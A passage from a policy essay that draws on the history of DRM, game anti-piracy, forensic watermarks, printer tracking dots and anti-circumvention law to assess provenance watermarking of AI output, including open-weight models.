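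Halderman and Felten partly blame the suppliers' incentives. A start-up that sells copy protection has less reputation to lose than a large record company and gains from having its software on as many computers as possible, so it will take more risks. They also argue that the method itself pushed both suppliers towards spyware. The software did nothing for the buyer, so the supplier had to get it installed, and keep it installed, against the buyer's wishes. Spyware designers face the same two problems, and the suppliers of XCP and MediaMax had separately adopted similar solutions.

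The software on its discs gave Sony BMG very little protection. It had almost no effect on Mac or Linux computers, and one unprotected copy on a file-sharing network was enough to supply everyone else. Halderman and Felten thought the company could only have hoped to reduce casual copying between friends, and they judged such systems mostly ineffective even at controlling what buyers did with their discs.

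A developer who tried to make a run-time watermark difficult to remove from an open model would face much the same problem as Sony BMG's suppliers, because the watermark doesn't benefit the person running the model. The watermarking code would also be harder to hide than XCP, because users of open models can often read the source code.

### Apple's protected downloads

Apple opened its iTunes Music Store in 2003, and the major record companies insisted that it encrypt the songs. Customers could play them on an iPod but not on portable players from other manufacturers, so someone who had bought hundreds of songs would lose the use of them by switching to a rival's player. The encryption that the record companies had demanded to prevent copying therefore also protected Apple, their largest online retailer, from its competitors.

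In February 2007 Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, published an open letter, *Thoughts on Music*, urging the record companies to stop requiring copy protection on the songs Apple sold. He said their contracts gave Apple only a few weeks to repair any break in its encryption before they could withdraw their music. He argued that if Apple licensed the system to other manufacturers, its secrets would leak more easily and repairs would take longer. He also pointed out that the same companies sold most of their music on unprotected CDs. He estimated that less than 3% of the songs on an average iPod came from the iTunes store. Jobs had his own reasons for blaming the record companies, since Norway's consumer ombudsman was pressing Apple to let other devices play its songs.

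EMI, one of the four major record companies, agreed to sell its whole catalogue without copy protection in April 2007. Its head of digital operations, Barney Wragg, told Zhang (*Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, 2014) that protection made music cumbersome for customers and had never stopped flagrant piracy. Other companies stopped inviting him to industry meetings. Warner's chief executive publicly rejected selling music without protection, but within months Warner, Universal and Sony BMG were selling some unprotected songs through Amazon. By April 2009 they had also removed protection from their songs on iTunes, and Apple had accepted the more flexible prices they wanted. Each file still contained the buyer's details, so the industry could trace copies.

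### What removing protection did to sales

EMI's two-year lead allowed the economist Laurina Zhang to estimate how protection affected sales. She compared the change in EMI's online album sales after April 2007 with that at the other three companies, which still protected most of their music. If EMI's sales rose relative to theirs, removing protection was a likely cause.

Zhang picked 900 artists at random from 4,063 signed to the four companies and collected all their albums. After exclusions, the sample had 5,864 albums by 634 artists, released between 1975 and 2006. The sales figures covered the United States and counted ten downloaded songs as one album. In simplified form, the model was:

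log(monthly online sales + 1) = β × (EMI album after April 2007) + album effect + month effect + other controls

The album effect accounts for some albums always selling better than others, and the month effect accounts for changes across the whole market. β then measures how much more sales of EMI's albums rose than sales of the others. Zhang's main estimate of β was 0.099, or a rise of about 10%.

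The published version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* also reports that sales rose 10% overall. Sales of less popular albums rose by 40%, while top sellers did not benefit. Zhang attributes the difference to sharing, which helps listeners discover obscure music, whereas they already know the hits from the radio. In the 2014 version, Zhang tested this with artists who had recorded for both EMI and another company. When EMI removed protection from its albums, these artists' less popular albums on other labels sold better too, although most of those were still protected.

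The result for hits is much less certain than "did not benefit" suggests. For albums that had sold more than a million copies in their first three years, the 2014 estimate was compatible with anything from a 32% fall to a 23% rise. These albums made up 69% of sales in the sample, while those below 50,000 copies made up 2%. Because the model gives an obscure album as much weight as a hit, an average rise of 10% need not mean 10% more income. Wragg recalled a rise of about 10% in EMI's digital sales, but he had been responsible for the decision.

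Zhang had no data on piracy, which may have increased with sales. EMI's unprotected songs on iTunes also had better sound quality at first, which could explain some of the gain. The study is good evidence that protection held back sales of obscure music, but weak evidence about whether it helped sell hits.

Record companies could use their own sales to judge whether copy protection was worth keeping. AI developers can't judge provenance marks this way, because most of the people who benefit from a mark never pay the developer.

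### When the licence servers closed

Protected songs could also stop working because the seller no longer wanted to support them. Some stores required each computer to get a key from the company's server, so a customer who bought a new computer needed a new key. In April 2008 Microsoft told customers of its closed MSN Music store that it would stop issuing keys at the end of August. After that, their songs would play only on computers that already had keys. After complaints, Microsoft promised to keep the service running until the end of 2011.

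Yahoo announced in July 2008 that it would turn off its music servers that September, and later offered customers compensation. Walmart made a similar announcement, then postponed the closure after customers objected. These customers had paid for their music, while people who had downloaded illegal copies lost nothing. Some PC games also became unplayable when publishers switched off their servers.

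A closure would affect provenance marks differently, since marked text or images would remain readable. But if a developer goes out of business and nobody else has its detector or key, no one can check the watermarks it left in millions of files.

### Does streaming show that protection won?

Streaming services such as Spotify encrypt their music, and streaming now brings in most of the record industry's income. One could reasonably object that the industry abandoned protection only for downloads.

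Streaming companies control a live service, so they can check each customer's account, update the app, replace keys and end access when a customer stops paying. Spotify's subscribers can save songs to their phones, but they must go online at least once every 30 days to keep them. Without encryption, a customer could subscribe for a month, save thousands of songs and cancel. Protection is therefore useful to streaming companies, and they can repair it much more easily than the studios could repair a DVD player in someone's home.

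Streaming services have far less control over the songs themselves. The same recordings are on sale as unprotected downloads and CDs, and unauthorised copies are easy to find. In December 2025 Anna's Archive, a pirate library, said it had copied about 86 million songs from Spotify, and Spotify confirmed that someone had bypassed its protection to get some of its audio files. Encryption has not made the music scarce, so subscribers pay mainly for convenience and a large catalogue.

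A closed AI model is like a streaming service, and an open-weight model is more like a download. Streaming companies have found no way to control music after it leaves their service, but they attracted most listeners away from unprotected files by offering something easier to use. If hosted AI models attract most users for the same reason, marks applied by the companies that run them could cover most AI-generated content without any control over open models. Those marks would still miss content from the people with the strongest reasons to avoid them.

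## PC games: protection that buys time

PC game publishers kept copy protection after record companies had dropped it from downloads, and they have the best evidence that it can be profitable. A big game earns much of its revenue in the first weeks after release, when the people who have been waiting for it pay full price. Protection can therefore be profitable even if pirates eventually break it, as long as that takes them several weeks.

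### Denuvo

The best-known protection for PC games is Denuvo Anti-Tamper, from an Austrian company that the security firm Irdeto bought in 2018. It first appeared in *FIFA 15* in September 2014. Stores such as Steam already check whether a customer owns a game, but pirates can easily remove a simple check. Denuvo protects the check by making the game's code hard to analyse and change. A newly installed game also has to contact a server for permission to run on that computer.

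Publishers license Denuvo for each game and keep paying while they use it. Documents leaked from the studio Crytek in 2020 reportedly listed a price of well over €100,000 for the first year of *Crysis Remastered* and €2,000 for each further month. A publisher that no longer needs the protection can remove it with an update, which film studios could not do with DVDs they had already sold. Square Enix often removes Denuvo about six months after release to save on the licence, according to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026).

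Pirates have to crack each game that uses Denuvo separately, whereas DeCSS worked on practically every DVD.

### What a few weeks are worth

In *Revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games*, William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much revenue Denuvo protects. He studied 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

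Volckmann looked at when games were cracked, because simply comparing pirated and unpirated games could mislead, since pirates may prefer popular games. Some games lost their protection within days and others kept it for months, and he treated the difference as largely a matter of luck. "I exploit the randomness with which Denuvo is cracked," he wrote, in a passage quoted by TweakTown. If a game's revenue dropped after it was cracked, compared with similar games that were still protected, piracy was a likely cause. He had no direct sales figures, so he estimated sales from the numbers of user reviews and players on Steam.

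Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports an estimated revenue loss of 20% when a game's protection was cracked in the first week and 5% when it was cracked after six weeks. According to heise's *Games*, games earned so little after twelve weeks that it made practically no difference whether the protection still held. Volckmann concluded that publishers could then remove the protection with little loss of revenue. Slashdot gives his average loss as 19%, while heise gives a mean of 15% and a median of 20% for the first twelve weeks.

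A game that would otherwise earn €10 million would lose about €2 million if its protection were broken in the first week, and about €500,000 if it were broken after six weeks. The delay would save €1.5 million, roughly ten times what Crytek reportedly paid for a year of protection.

The estimates also give a rough idea of when the money comes in. Suppose piracy takes the same fraction of sales in every week after the break. Then:

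loss = fraction of sales taken by piracy × share of revenue still to come

This estimate assumes that a crack removes the same fraction of a game's remaining revenue whenever it appears. At release all the revenue is still to come, so that fraction is about 20%, the total loss from a crack on that day. A crack after six weeks removes 5% of total revenue, which implies that a quarter of the revenue was still to come. Protection that lasts six weeks would therefore cover the other three quarters.

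Volckmann's method has some weaknesses. Review and player counts are imperfect substitutes for sales, particularly if news of a break changes how many buyers leave reviews. The timing of breaks may not be random, since skilled pirates might start with the most eagerly awaited games. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study cannot count customers who refused to buy a game because of it. There may be a fair number of them, since research at the Rotterdam School of Management, described in RSM's *Studie*, suggested that players rate games with Denuvo lower than games without it.

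A publisher deciding whether to buy a licence would need to subtract those lost customers from Volckmann's figures. Still, his study is much better evidence for copy protection than the film industry's estimates of total piracy losses, because it measures what happened when protection failed.

### Shorter delays in 2026

For several years very few people could break current versions of Denuvo, and many games kept their protection far longer than twelve weeks. That changed in 2026. In September, InternetUA reported that pirates had broken six well-known games in about a day. Most were older games, such as *Mortal Kombat 1*, which had been on sale since 2023, so by Volckmann's estimate its publisher had little left to lose.

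New games matter more to publishers, and some of these also lost their protection quickly. Capcom's *Pragmata* kept its protection for about a month, and *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* lost it around the time of release. If Volckmann's estimates still apply, Capcom lost between 5% and 20% of the game's PC revenue, and the publisher of *LEGO Batman* lost about 20%. A publisher can therefore pay for Denuvo and get almost no delay, though two games are too few to show how long it now lasts on average.

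One person, known online as voices38, was responsible for most of the September releases. Later that month Denuvo sued voices38 over 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). Such lawsuits are rare, according to Wilson's *Denuvo is suing someone for cracking their DRM* (2026). This one had an effect before any judgment, when a separate group called DenuvOwO announced that it was stopping after Irdeto went to court to identify voices38, according to Sobiraj's *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (2026).

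Suing individuals may work better for Denuvo than it did for the film studios. By the time the studios sued over DeCSS, anyone could host a copy of the finished program. Breaking each new Denuvo game still takes someone with unusual skills, so the next few releases could stay protected for longer if even two or three of these people give up.

### What paying customers put up with

Many players believe Denuvo slows games down. In 2021, technical reviewers at Digital Foundry compared the official version of Capcom's *Resident Evil Village* with a pirated one and found the pirated version ran more smoothly. Capcom then adjusted its anti-piracy software in an update, and performance improved. But the game used Denuvo and Capcom's own protection, and the pirates had disabled both, so the comparison could not show which one had slowed the game.

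When testers compared other games before and after publishers removed Denuvo, some found shorter loading times without it, while others saw little or no change in how smoothly the game ran. Publishers often make other changes in the same update, so these tests are hard to interpret. Irdeto denies that Denuvo noticeably affects performance. In 2023 it said it planned to give independent reviewers nearly identical versions of games with and without Denuvo, which would be a much fairer test.

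Activation limits caused an earlier dispute. In 2008 Electronic Arts (EA) released *Spore* with SecuROM, a system whose developers later founded Denuvo. Buyers could activate the game on only three computers, a limit EA raised to five after complaints, and some customers brought a class action. Pirated copies had no limit. Denuvo usually allows five activations in a day, which rarely affects ordinary players but can lock out reviewers who test a game on many machines.

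Some publishers went further and required a constant internet connection. When EA released *SimCity* in March 2013, its servers were overloaded, and many buyers could not play for days, even alone. EA added servers and offered customers a free game as compensation. The developer had said the game relied on the servers for some of its calculations, but a year later it released an update that let people play offline. The game had depended on servers in the weeks after release, when EA stood to earn the most and servers are most likely to fail.

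### When publishers close the servers

A game that needs a server stops working when the publisher turns the server off. Ubisoft shut down the servers for its racing game *The Crew* in spring 2024, and the game became unplayable even for people who had only raced alone. The French consumer group UFC-Que Choisir sued in March 2026. Ubisoft answered that players had bought limited access, not full ownership, according to Aaj TV's *EU rules out mandate to keep video games playable, seeks voluntary code* (2026).

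The closure of *The Crew* also led to a campaign called Stop Killing Games. Its supporters petitioned the European Commission for a law requiring publishers to leave games playable when they end support. The petition collected more than 1.29 million valid signatures and reached the required threshold in 24 member states (European Commission, 2026). The organisers said they wanted the law to cover only future games.

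The European Commission declined to propose such a law in June 2026. Its *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens’ Initiative* (2026) says the law "would not be proportionate". Copyright owners may decide when a licence ends, and handing over server software could expose trade secrets. Publishers would have to pay for engineering work and might need to renew licences for music or brands in the game. Players could also face security risks on unmaintained servers.

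The Commission pointed out that buyers may already have a right to a partial refund. Someone who pays in advance for five years and loses the game after four is entitled to a refund for the fifth. Most disputes will be harder to settle, because if the contract has no fixed term, the refund depends on how long the buyer could reasonably have expected the game to last. The European Court of Justice has not yet ruled on how to apply the directive that grants these refunds.

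The Commission's objections are much stronger for large multiplayer games than for single-player games that contact a server only to check that the customer has paid. European consumer groups argued that publishers could easily keep these single-player games working, because the server does nothing else for them. The Commission acknowledged that some games go online only for copy protection, but it proposed no separate rule for them.

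The European Commission instead promised to start talks by the end of 2026 on a voluntary code of conduct. EGDF, the European game developers' federation, welcomed the idea. The founder of Stop Killing Games still expects the law to change and says the Commission "is no longer the deciding factor" (Bailey, 2026, *EU rules against Stop Killing Games*).

Campaigners came closer to a law in California. The Protect Our Games Act would require publishers to keep games usable for three years after the last sale and to provide some way of playing a discontinued game, such as an offline mode (Rodriguez-Amat, 2026, *Stop Killing Videogames*). The State Assembly passed the bill by 43 votes to 16 in May 2026. It then failed in a Senate committee, with four votes for, three against and four abstentions (Engadget, *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote*). The committee agreed that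 it could reconsider the bill.

Without such a law, players mostly have to rescue games themselves. The European Commission found that few publishers keep closed games playable, and that fans more often do so by working out how the software functions or running their own servers. Restoring these games, which people have paid for, takes some of the same skills as piracy.

### What a delay would be worth for provenance

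A delay of a few weeks helps much less with marking AI output than with protecting game sales. People can use downloaded weights for years, so the first weeks account for a much smaller share of a model's output than of a game's revenue. If people use an open-weight model equally heavily for two years, and someone publishes a version without the watermark after twelve weeks, the model will have produced only 12/104, or about 12%, of its output by then. After that, anyone who wants unmarked output can get it, although people who don't care about the watermark may keep using the marked version.

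Actual use won't be so even. If most users move to a newer model after a few months, the first twelve weeks will account for a larger share of a model's use. But the older weights will still work, and the people with the most to hide can choose whichever model suits them.

Older models also cause a problem that game publishers don't have. A pirated game from 2018 won't satisfy someone who wants to play *Pragmata*, but almost any unmarked model can write fake product reviews. A watermark on the newest model therefore affects only work that older unmarked models do badly.

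It may also be hard to know how long the watermark has lasted. Pirates usually announce that they have broken a game, so its publisher finds out quickly. A fraudster who removes a watermark has good reason to keep quiet, as SlySoft probably did with its key for high-definition discs, so the watermark may be broken long before the public learns of it.

A short delay could still be useful around a single event such as an election. A forged recording of a candidate can do most harm in the last days before the vote, so a watermark can help if nobody breaks it before polling day. If a developer releases a model two months before the vote and its watermark lasts three months, forgeries made with that model will carry a detectable mark until the vote.

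This is the closest equivalent to a game's launch, but only if the model comes out shortly before the vote and older unmarked models are noticeably worse at forging recordings. A developer worried about a particular election could also release the weights after it, which would prevent forgers from using the new model before the vote, whether or not it had a watermark.

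## Marks that trace copies or instruct devices: film screeners, printers and the broadcast flag

Forensic marks, the closest precedents for AI provenance marks, have helped investigators trace leaked films and printed pages. Film companies and regulators also tried marks that instructed home equipment to refuse certain copies.

### Film screeners

Before the annual film awards, studios send voters and critics copies of new films, called screeners. Many of these films are still in cinemas or not yet released, so for years a leaked screener was the best copy a pirate could get.

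For the 2004 Academy Awards, studios began putting a different watermark in each voter's copy. Voters also had to sign an agreement before they received any films. Carmine Caridi, an actor who had belonged to the Academy for about 22 years, signed in October 2003. He promised to know where his screeners were at all times and not to copy them, sell them or give them away, according to *Warner Bros. Entertainment Inc. v. Caridi* (C.D. Cal. 2004). Around 18 December he signed for his copy of *The Last Samurai*, which soon appeared on the internet.

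Investigators found Caridi's watermark in seven films online, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Illinois Man who Distributed Illegally Copied Movies Pleads Guilty* (2004). Caridi admitted sending his screeners to Russell Sprague in Illinois, who copied them. The FBI arrested Sprague on 22 January, five weeks after Caridi signed for *The Last Samurai*.

Caridi had been sending Sprague about 60 films a year for at least three years, according to the FBI's *Chicago Man Arrested For Criminal Copyright Infringement* (2004). Investigators caught him in the first season of individual watermarks. The marks probably explain why he was caught then and not earlier, although the studios were also more worried about piracy by then and may have looked harder.

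The Academy's board voted unanimously to expel Caridi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Academy ousts actor involved in ‘screener’ flap*. Sprague pleaded guilty to criminal copyright infringement. Caridi never answered a lawsuit from Warner Bros., and the judge ordered him to pay $300,000, the maximum for two films. These penalties did not remove the films from circulation. Caridi's copy and two recordings made in cinemas had already supplied pirated discs in more than 21 countries, according to Warner Bros.'s *Carmine Caridi, Motion Picture Academy Member Who Handed Over His Awards Screeners* (2004).

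Later leaks were harder to attribute to the person assigned the copy. In December 2015 investigators traced a leak of *The Hateful Eight* to a disc meant for Andrew Kosove, the co-head of a production company. An assistant had signed for the disc, and Kosove said he had never seen it, according to LAist's *'The Hateful Eight' Leak Traced Back To Hollywood CEO*. A year earlier, a watermark had linked another leaked film to the television host Ellen DeGeneres, but a junior employee turned out to be responsible.

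William Morarity, who leaked *The Revenant* in the same month as the Kosove leak, copied the film while working on a studio lot, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Lancaster Man Sentenced and Ordered to Pay More Than $1 Million*. He was not on any list of recipients. More than a million people were able to download the film within six weeks. Morarity received eight months of home detention and had to pay the studio $1.12 million. The department did not say whether a watermark helped to find him.

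Screener leaks have become much less common. Andy Baio, who tracks piracy of Oscar-nominated films, found that the share leaked from screeners fell from 89% in 2003 and 2004 to 33% in 2015, according to Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD*. By 2021 it was below 10%.

These figures are weak evidence for watermarking, because pirates had found other sources. In 2015, 34 of the 36 nominated films were online in some form, and in 2021 a high-quality copy of every nominee was available before the ceremony. TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed* attributes the decline in pirated screeners mostly to shorter gaps between cinema and home release. Pirates have little use for a screener once they can copy the film from a streaming service.

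Police broke up EVO, a group known for leaking screeners early, and such leaks seemed to stop in late 2022. Two Oscar nominees leaked in January 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirates Surprise as Oscar-Nominated Movie Screeners Leak Online Again* (2025), and the pirates' labels suggested that both came from online viewing services. The Academy now streams films with forensic watermarks to more than 10,000 members, according to its supplier, Brightcove, in *How the Academy Awards secured films for Oscar® voters* (2025). Streaming removes the risk that someone in an office will borrow a mailed disc, but members can still share passwords.

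### Printer tracking dots

Many colour laser printers add a pattern of yellow dots to every page. The dots are less than a millimetre across and almost invisible without a magnifying glass or blue light. In October 2005 a team led by EFF decoded the dots from one line of Xerox printers and found that they recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing.

According to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, the US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeit money, acknowledged that it had arranged the marking with certain printer manufacturers. Xerox had previously said that only the Secret Service could read the code. Because the manufacturers added the dots, people who bought the printers didn't have to do anything.

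EFF later obtained government documents suggesting that all the major manufacturers of colour laser printers had secretly agreed to make their output traceable. In 2017 it thought every recent model probably carried some kind of tracking code, not necessarily in yellow dots. As far as EFF knew, printers that used other technologies did not deliberately record their serial numbers on the page.

The dots became widely known in June 2017, when the FBI arrested Reality Winner, a contractor at a US intelligence agency, for sending a classified report to the news site The Intercept. The site published a scan of the printout, and a security blog used the dots in it to work out that the report was printed on 9 May at 6:20, according to Boing Boing's *Reality Winner was outed by invisible dot patterns added by printers* (2017). The FBI also believed Winner had printed it around 9 May.

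The FBI's published evidence against Winner doesn't mention the dots, though many people concluded that they had given her away. In *Criminal Complaint*, the agent Justin Garrick (2017) wrote that The Intercept had shown the document to the agency, which noticed creases and inferred that someone had carried out a printed copy. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report. Of the six, only Winner's work computer showed e-mail contact with the site, and she confessed when Garrick questioned her. Fortune (2017) reasonably called the computer records a far bigger giveaway than the dots. But Garrick said that his statement left out some of what he knew, so the dots may have helped.

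Even if investigators did use the dots, the serial number would have identified only the printer, which several employees may have shared. Investigators would still have needed the agency's records to find out who was using it at 6:20.

In 2018 researchers at TU Dresden examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and found types of dot pattern that nobody had described before. They released an app that can read the dots and mask them (TU Dresden, *Yellow dots identify printers*, 2018). *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents* (2018), by Richter, Escher and colleagues, describes the underlying work. Richter said he wanted to protect people who expose wrongdoing in companies or government.

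EFF had made a similar objection in 2005. The Secret Service said it used the dots only to investigate counterfeiting, but no law limited the government to that purpose, and people who print political pamphlets under a repressive government depend on anonymity. In *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission* (2008), the European commissioner Franco Frattini told a member of the European Parliament that he knew of no specific law on printer tracking. He thought the dots were not always personal data, but that using them to identify someone might violate the right to privacy.

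The argument for the dots is that they leave evidence on every counterfeit banknote without limiting what other users can print. But they leave the same evidence on those users' pages, and most of those users never learned of the dots or agreed to them. A provenance mark that identified the user of an AI model would raise the same objection, but one that only identified the output as AI-made would not.

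### Marks that devices had to obey

Three American schemes each used a different source of pressure to make manufacturers build equipment that obeyed a mark.

| Scheme | Equipment that had to read the mark | What obliged manufacturers | Equipment outside the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial copying rule, 1992 | Home digital audio recorders | An Act of Congress | Computers, professional recorders |
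| Cinavia, compulsory from 2012 | Blu-ray players | The AACS disc licence | DVD players, many older Blu-ray players, unlicensed media software |
| Broadcast flag, due in July 2005 | Digital television receivers | A federal regulation, which a court struck down | Receivers already sold |

The serial copying rule was part of the Audio Home Recording Act, a compromise over digital tape recorders, which record companies feared would allow an endless chain of perfect copies. The Act, reproduced in Stanford's *Chapter 10. Digital Audio Recording Devices and Media*, bans importing, making or distributing a digital audio recorder without the Serial Copy Management System or an equivalent. Recorders with this system read a signal that accompanies the music, and let the owner make any number of copies of an original but no copies of those copies. Manufacturers also pay a royalty of 2% of the wholesale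 price, which goes to the music industry.

The rule missed the equipment that people soon used to copy music. Record companies sued over Diamond's Rio MP3 player, arguing that it had to include the copying system and that Diamond owed the royalty. Judge O'Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, held that the Rio was not a digital audio recording device under the Act, because it copied from a computer's hard drive and could not record from a broadcast or a music disc. Harvard's summary of the case explains that the Act did not cover computers either, because making audio copies was not their primary purpose.

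Courts have continued to read the Act this way. Musicians and record companies later argued that the Act covered hard drives built into cars because the drives stored songs in a separate section of the disk. A court rejected this argument because the disk as a whole also contained computer programs, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

Verance, whose watermark had been part of the SDMI challenge, also made Cinavia, an inaudible mark in a film's soundtrack that can survive recording with a camcorder in a cinema. If a Blu-ray player with a detector finds the mark on, for example, a home-made disc, it stops the film or mutes the sound. From February 2012 the AACS licensing body required new Blu-ray players to have the detector. Manufacturers accepted this, as they had accepted region codes, because they needed the licence. But a pirated film that was muted on a Blu-ray player would still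 play normally on a laptop with free media software.

American television stations broadcast without encryption, so the makers of television receivers needed no licence or key from the studios. In November 2003 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, tried to fill this gap with the broadcast flag, a piece of data in the television signal. Receivers made from July 2005 would have had to check for the flag and stop viewers from freely sharing marked programmes over the internet. The FCC also wanted receivers that ordinary users could not easily modify to ignore the flag, but it did not settle how open-source receivers, which users are free to modify, could comply.

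Librarians and consumer groups challenged the rule in American Library Association v. FCC (2005). To bring the case, they had to show that the flag would probably harm at least one of their members, so they cited a university library that sent television extracts to students taking courses from home. A federal appeal court unanimously struck down the rule in May, eight weeks before it was due to take effect. It held that Congress had given the FCC power over broadcasts, but not over what a television does with a programme after receiving it. Congress never passed a law granting that power, and the FCC formally deleted the rule in 2011.

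The court did not decide whether the flag would have worked. Even with the rule in force, millions of existing receivers would have ignored the flag.

A law requiring software to add a watermark at run time would face the same difficulty as the 1992 Act. Open-weight models run on general-purpose computers, which Congress left out of the Act because they have so many other uses.

### Could marks trace a downloaded model?

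Screener watermarks were most useful when the studio knew who had each copy, but an anonymous download leaves no record of who received it. If a hosting platform required accounts and marked every copy differently, the marks could be short. A mark of n bits can distinguish 2ⁿ copies, so 14 bits are enough for the Academy's 10,000 members, and 22 bits would cover a month's downloads of gpt-oss-120b.

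The platform's records would still name only the first recipient, who may have done nothing wrong, because open-weight licences commonly allow users to pass the model on. Caridi, by contrast, had promised not to lend his screeners to anyone. Investigators would also usually have only a text or an image, so the mark would have to carry over from the weights into everything that copy produced.

Printer marking was easier to arrange because few companies made printers. AI resembles printing more closely in this respect, since few companies can afford to train the most capable open-weight models and a government could negotiate with most of them. But a company that agreed to mark its model's outputs could not control the retrained versions that users often publish. Printer makers did not face this problem, because a buyer can't modify a printer and give away copies of it.

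Most people also had little reason to remove the marks from their printouts. The dots don't spoil the page, and few people knew about them before 2005. Most users would probably leave a watermark in an AI model's output for the same reason, if it didn't make the output worse. Fraudsters would still want to remove it, as would dissidents if it could identify them. The Dresden app is likewise most useful to people who fear being traced.

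Studios could keep their detectors private because they were looking for their own films, and for years the Secret Service was apparently the only reader of the printer dots. Police investigating a fraud could likewise ask an AI developer to check a suspicious letter without the developer making its detector public. That would not help people who want to check a video they have seen online. California will require large online platforms to read provenance data, which is meant to help these people. But platforms can read only marks for which they have a detector, and the more companies have a detector, the harder it will be to keep private.

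## Laws against circumvention and against removing marks

Copyright law backs technical measures with two bans, one on defeating a lock on a work and the other on removing information about the work's author or owner. Both bans come from two treaties that members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, adopted in December 1996. The United States put them into sections 1201 and 1202 of its Copyright Act through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The European Union put them into Articles 6 and 7 of its 2001 copyright directive.

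Removing a provenance mark looks more like a breach of the second ban, but courts and regulators have far more experience with the first.

### What section 1201 forbids

Section 1201, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12*, distinguishes locks on access from locks on copying. Nobody may bypass an access lock without the copyright owner's authority. The Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* gives the examples of decrypting a Blu-ray disc to play it on an unauthorised device and getting around a streaming service's password. Bypassing a lock that only prevents copying is legal, although the copying itself may infringe copyright.

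The ban on tools covers both kinds of lock. It applies to a tool that is designed mainly for circumvention, has little other commercial use, or is marketed by its supplier for circumvention.

Congress did not require manufacturers to build equipment that responds to copy protection, except for analogue video recorders. From April 2000, new VHS recorders had to respond to a signal that spoiled unauthorised copies. In return, nobody could use the signal to stop people recording free television.

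A provenance watermark restricts neither access nor copying, so section 1201 doesn't protect it. The statute might protect a watermark that players checked in order to reject copies, as SDMI planned.

Article 6 of the European directive goes further than section 1201 by also forbidding people to bypass a lock on copying. The ban applies only if they know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that they are doing so. If a lock prevents certain lawful uses, such as copying by libraries, member states must make sure copyright owners provide a way around it. This duty doesn't cover works that customers get on demand under a contract, which include most streaming and downloads.

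### Garage doors and printer cartridges

Some American manufacturers tried to use section 1201 against competitors who had copied nothing of value. Chamberlain made garage door openers, and Skylink sold a universal remote control that worked with them. Chamberlain argued that the remote bypassed a lock on the software inside its openers. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit ruled for Skylink in 2004 because people who buy a garage door opener may use the software in it. The court held that section 1201 applies only when the access has a reasonable connection to the rights that copyright protects.

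Lexmark's printers checked for a chip in each toner cartridge, which blocked many refilled cartridges. Static Control sold a replacement chip that passed the check. In 2004, a federal appeals court lifted an order against Static Control. It reasoned that the check did not control access to the printer's software, because anyone who owned the printer could read the software directly from its memory.

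The two rulings made it harder to use copyright law to control the market for remotes or toner, much as the Australian High Court had refused to protect Sony's division of the world into markets. But American courts disagree on whether circumvention must be connected to infringement, as Chamberlain required. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in MDY v. Blizzard (2010), a case about a program that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where many AI companies are based.

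### Researchers and repairers

In July 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in Las Vegas, where he had given a conference talk on weaknesses in the protection of electronic books. His employer, ElcomSoft, sold a program that removed Adobe's protection from such books. Adobe had complained to the FBI but withdrew its support for the prosecution within a week of the arrest. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in custody and could not go home to Russia until December, when prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if he testified. A jury acquitted ElcomSoft a year later.

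The charges concerned the program rather than the talk, but researchers still had reason to worry. The arrest came only three months after the record industry threatened Felten. Demonstrating a weakness also often requires writing software that exploits it, and section 1201 may treat that software as a circumvention tool.

Section 1201 has an exception for encryption research. The researcher must have obtained the work lawfully and made a good-faith effort to get permission first. Courts also consider the researcher's training and whether the findings were published in a way that helped infringers. The exception covers research on the scrambling of works, so a study of watermarks may not qualify.

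For other uses, people can ask for a temporary exemption. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the head of the Copyright Office, decides which lawful uses the ban is likely to obstruct. An exemption permits users to bypass a lock but does not protect anyone who supplies a tool for doing so. A restaurant may therefore be allowed to bypass the lock on a broken machine but be unable to buy a tool that does it.

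The 2024 decision (Federal Register, 2024) shows how narrow these exemptions can be. Public Knowledge, a campaign group, and iFixit, a company that sells repair parts and tools, asked for an exemption to repair commercial and industrial equipment. The FTC and the Justice Department's competition lawyers supported them, but they got an exemption only for food equipment in shops and restaurants. Vehicle owners gained access to the data their vehicles produce. Libraries asked to let researchers use preserved video games off library premises, but the Librarian of Congress refused after opponents warned that people would play the games for fun.

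AI researchers asked for an exemption from section 1201 to test generative AI systems for biased, sexually explicit or infringing output. They feared that the section barred them from getting around safeguards such as account checks. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, supported an exemption. It thought the section did not apply to most of this research, but it accepted academics' statements that the law had a "chilling effect" on them.

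The Librarian refused this request too. The Copyright Office had found that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. Suzy Wilson, an official there, said the refusal was not a judgment on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

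Some researchers welcomed these reasons. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office made clear that some common techniques, such as using prompts that defeat a model's guardrails or opening a new account after a ban, do not by themselves violate section 1201. But the researchers got no formal protection, and they may still face claims under other laws against hacking.

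The Office had narrowed the request to AI systems offered as online services, so its decision does not directly address models that researchers run themselves. Researchers do not need an account to test an open-weight model, and nobody can ban them for what they find.

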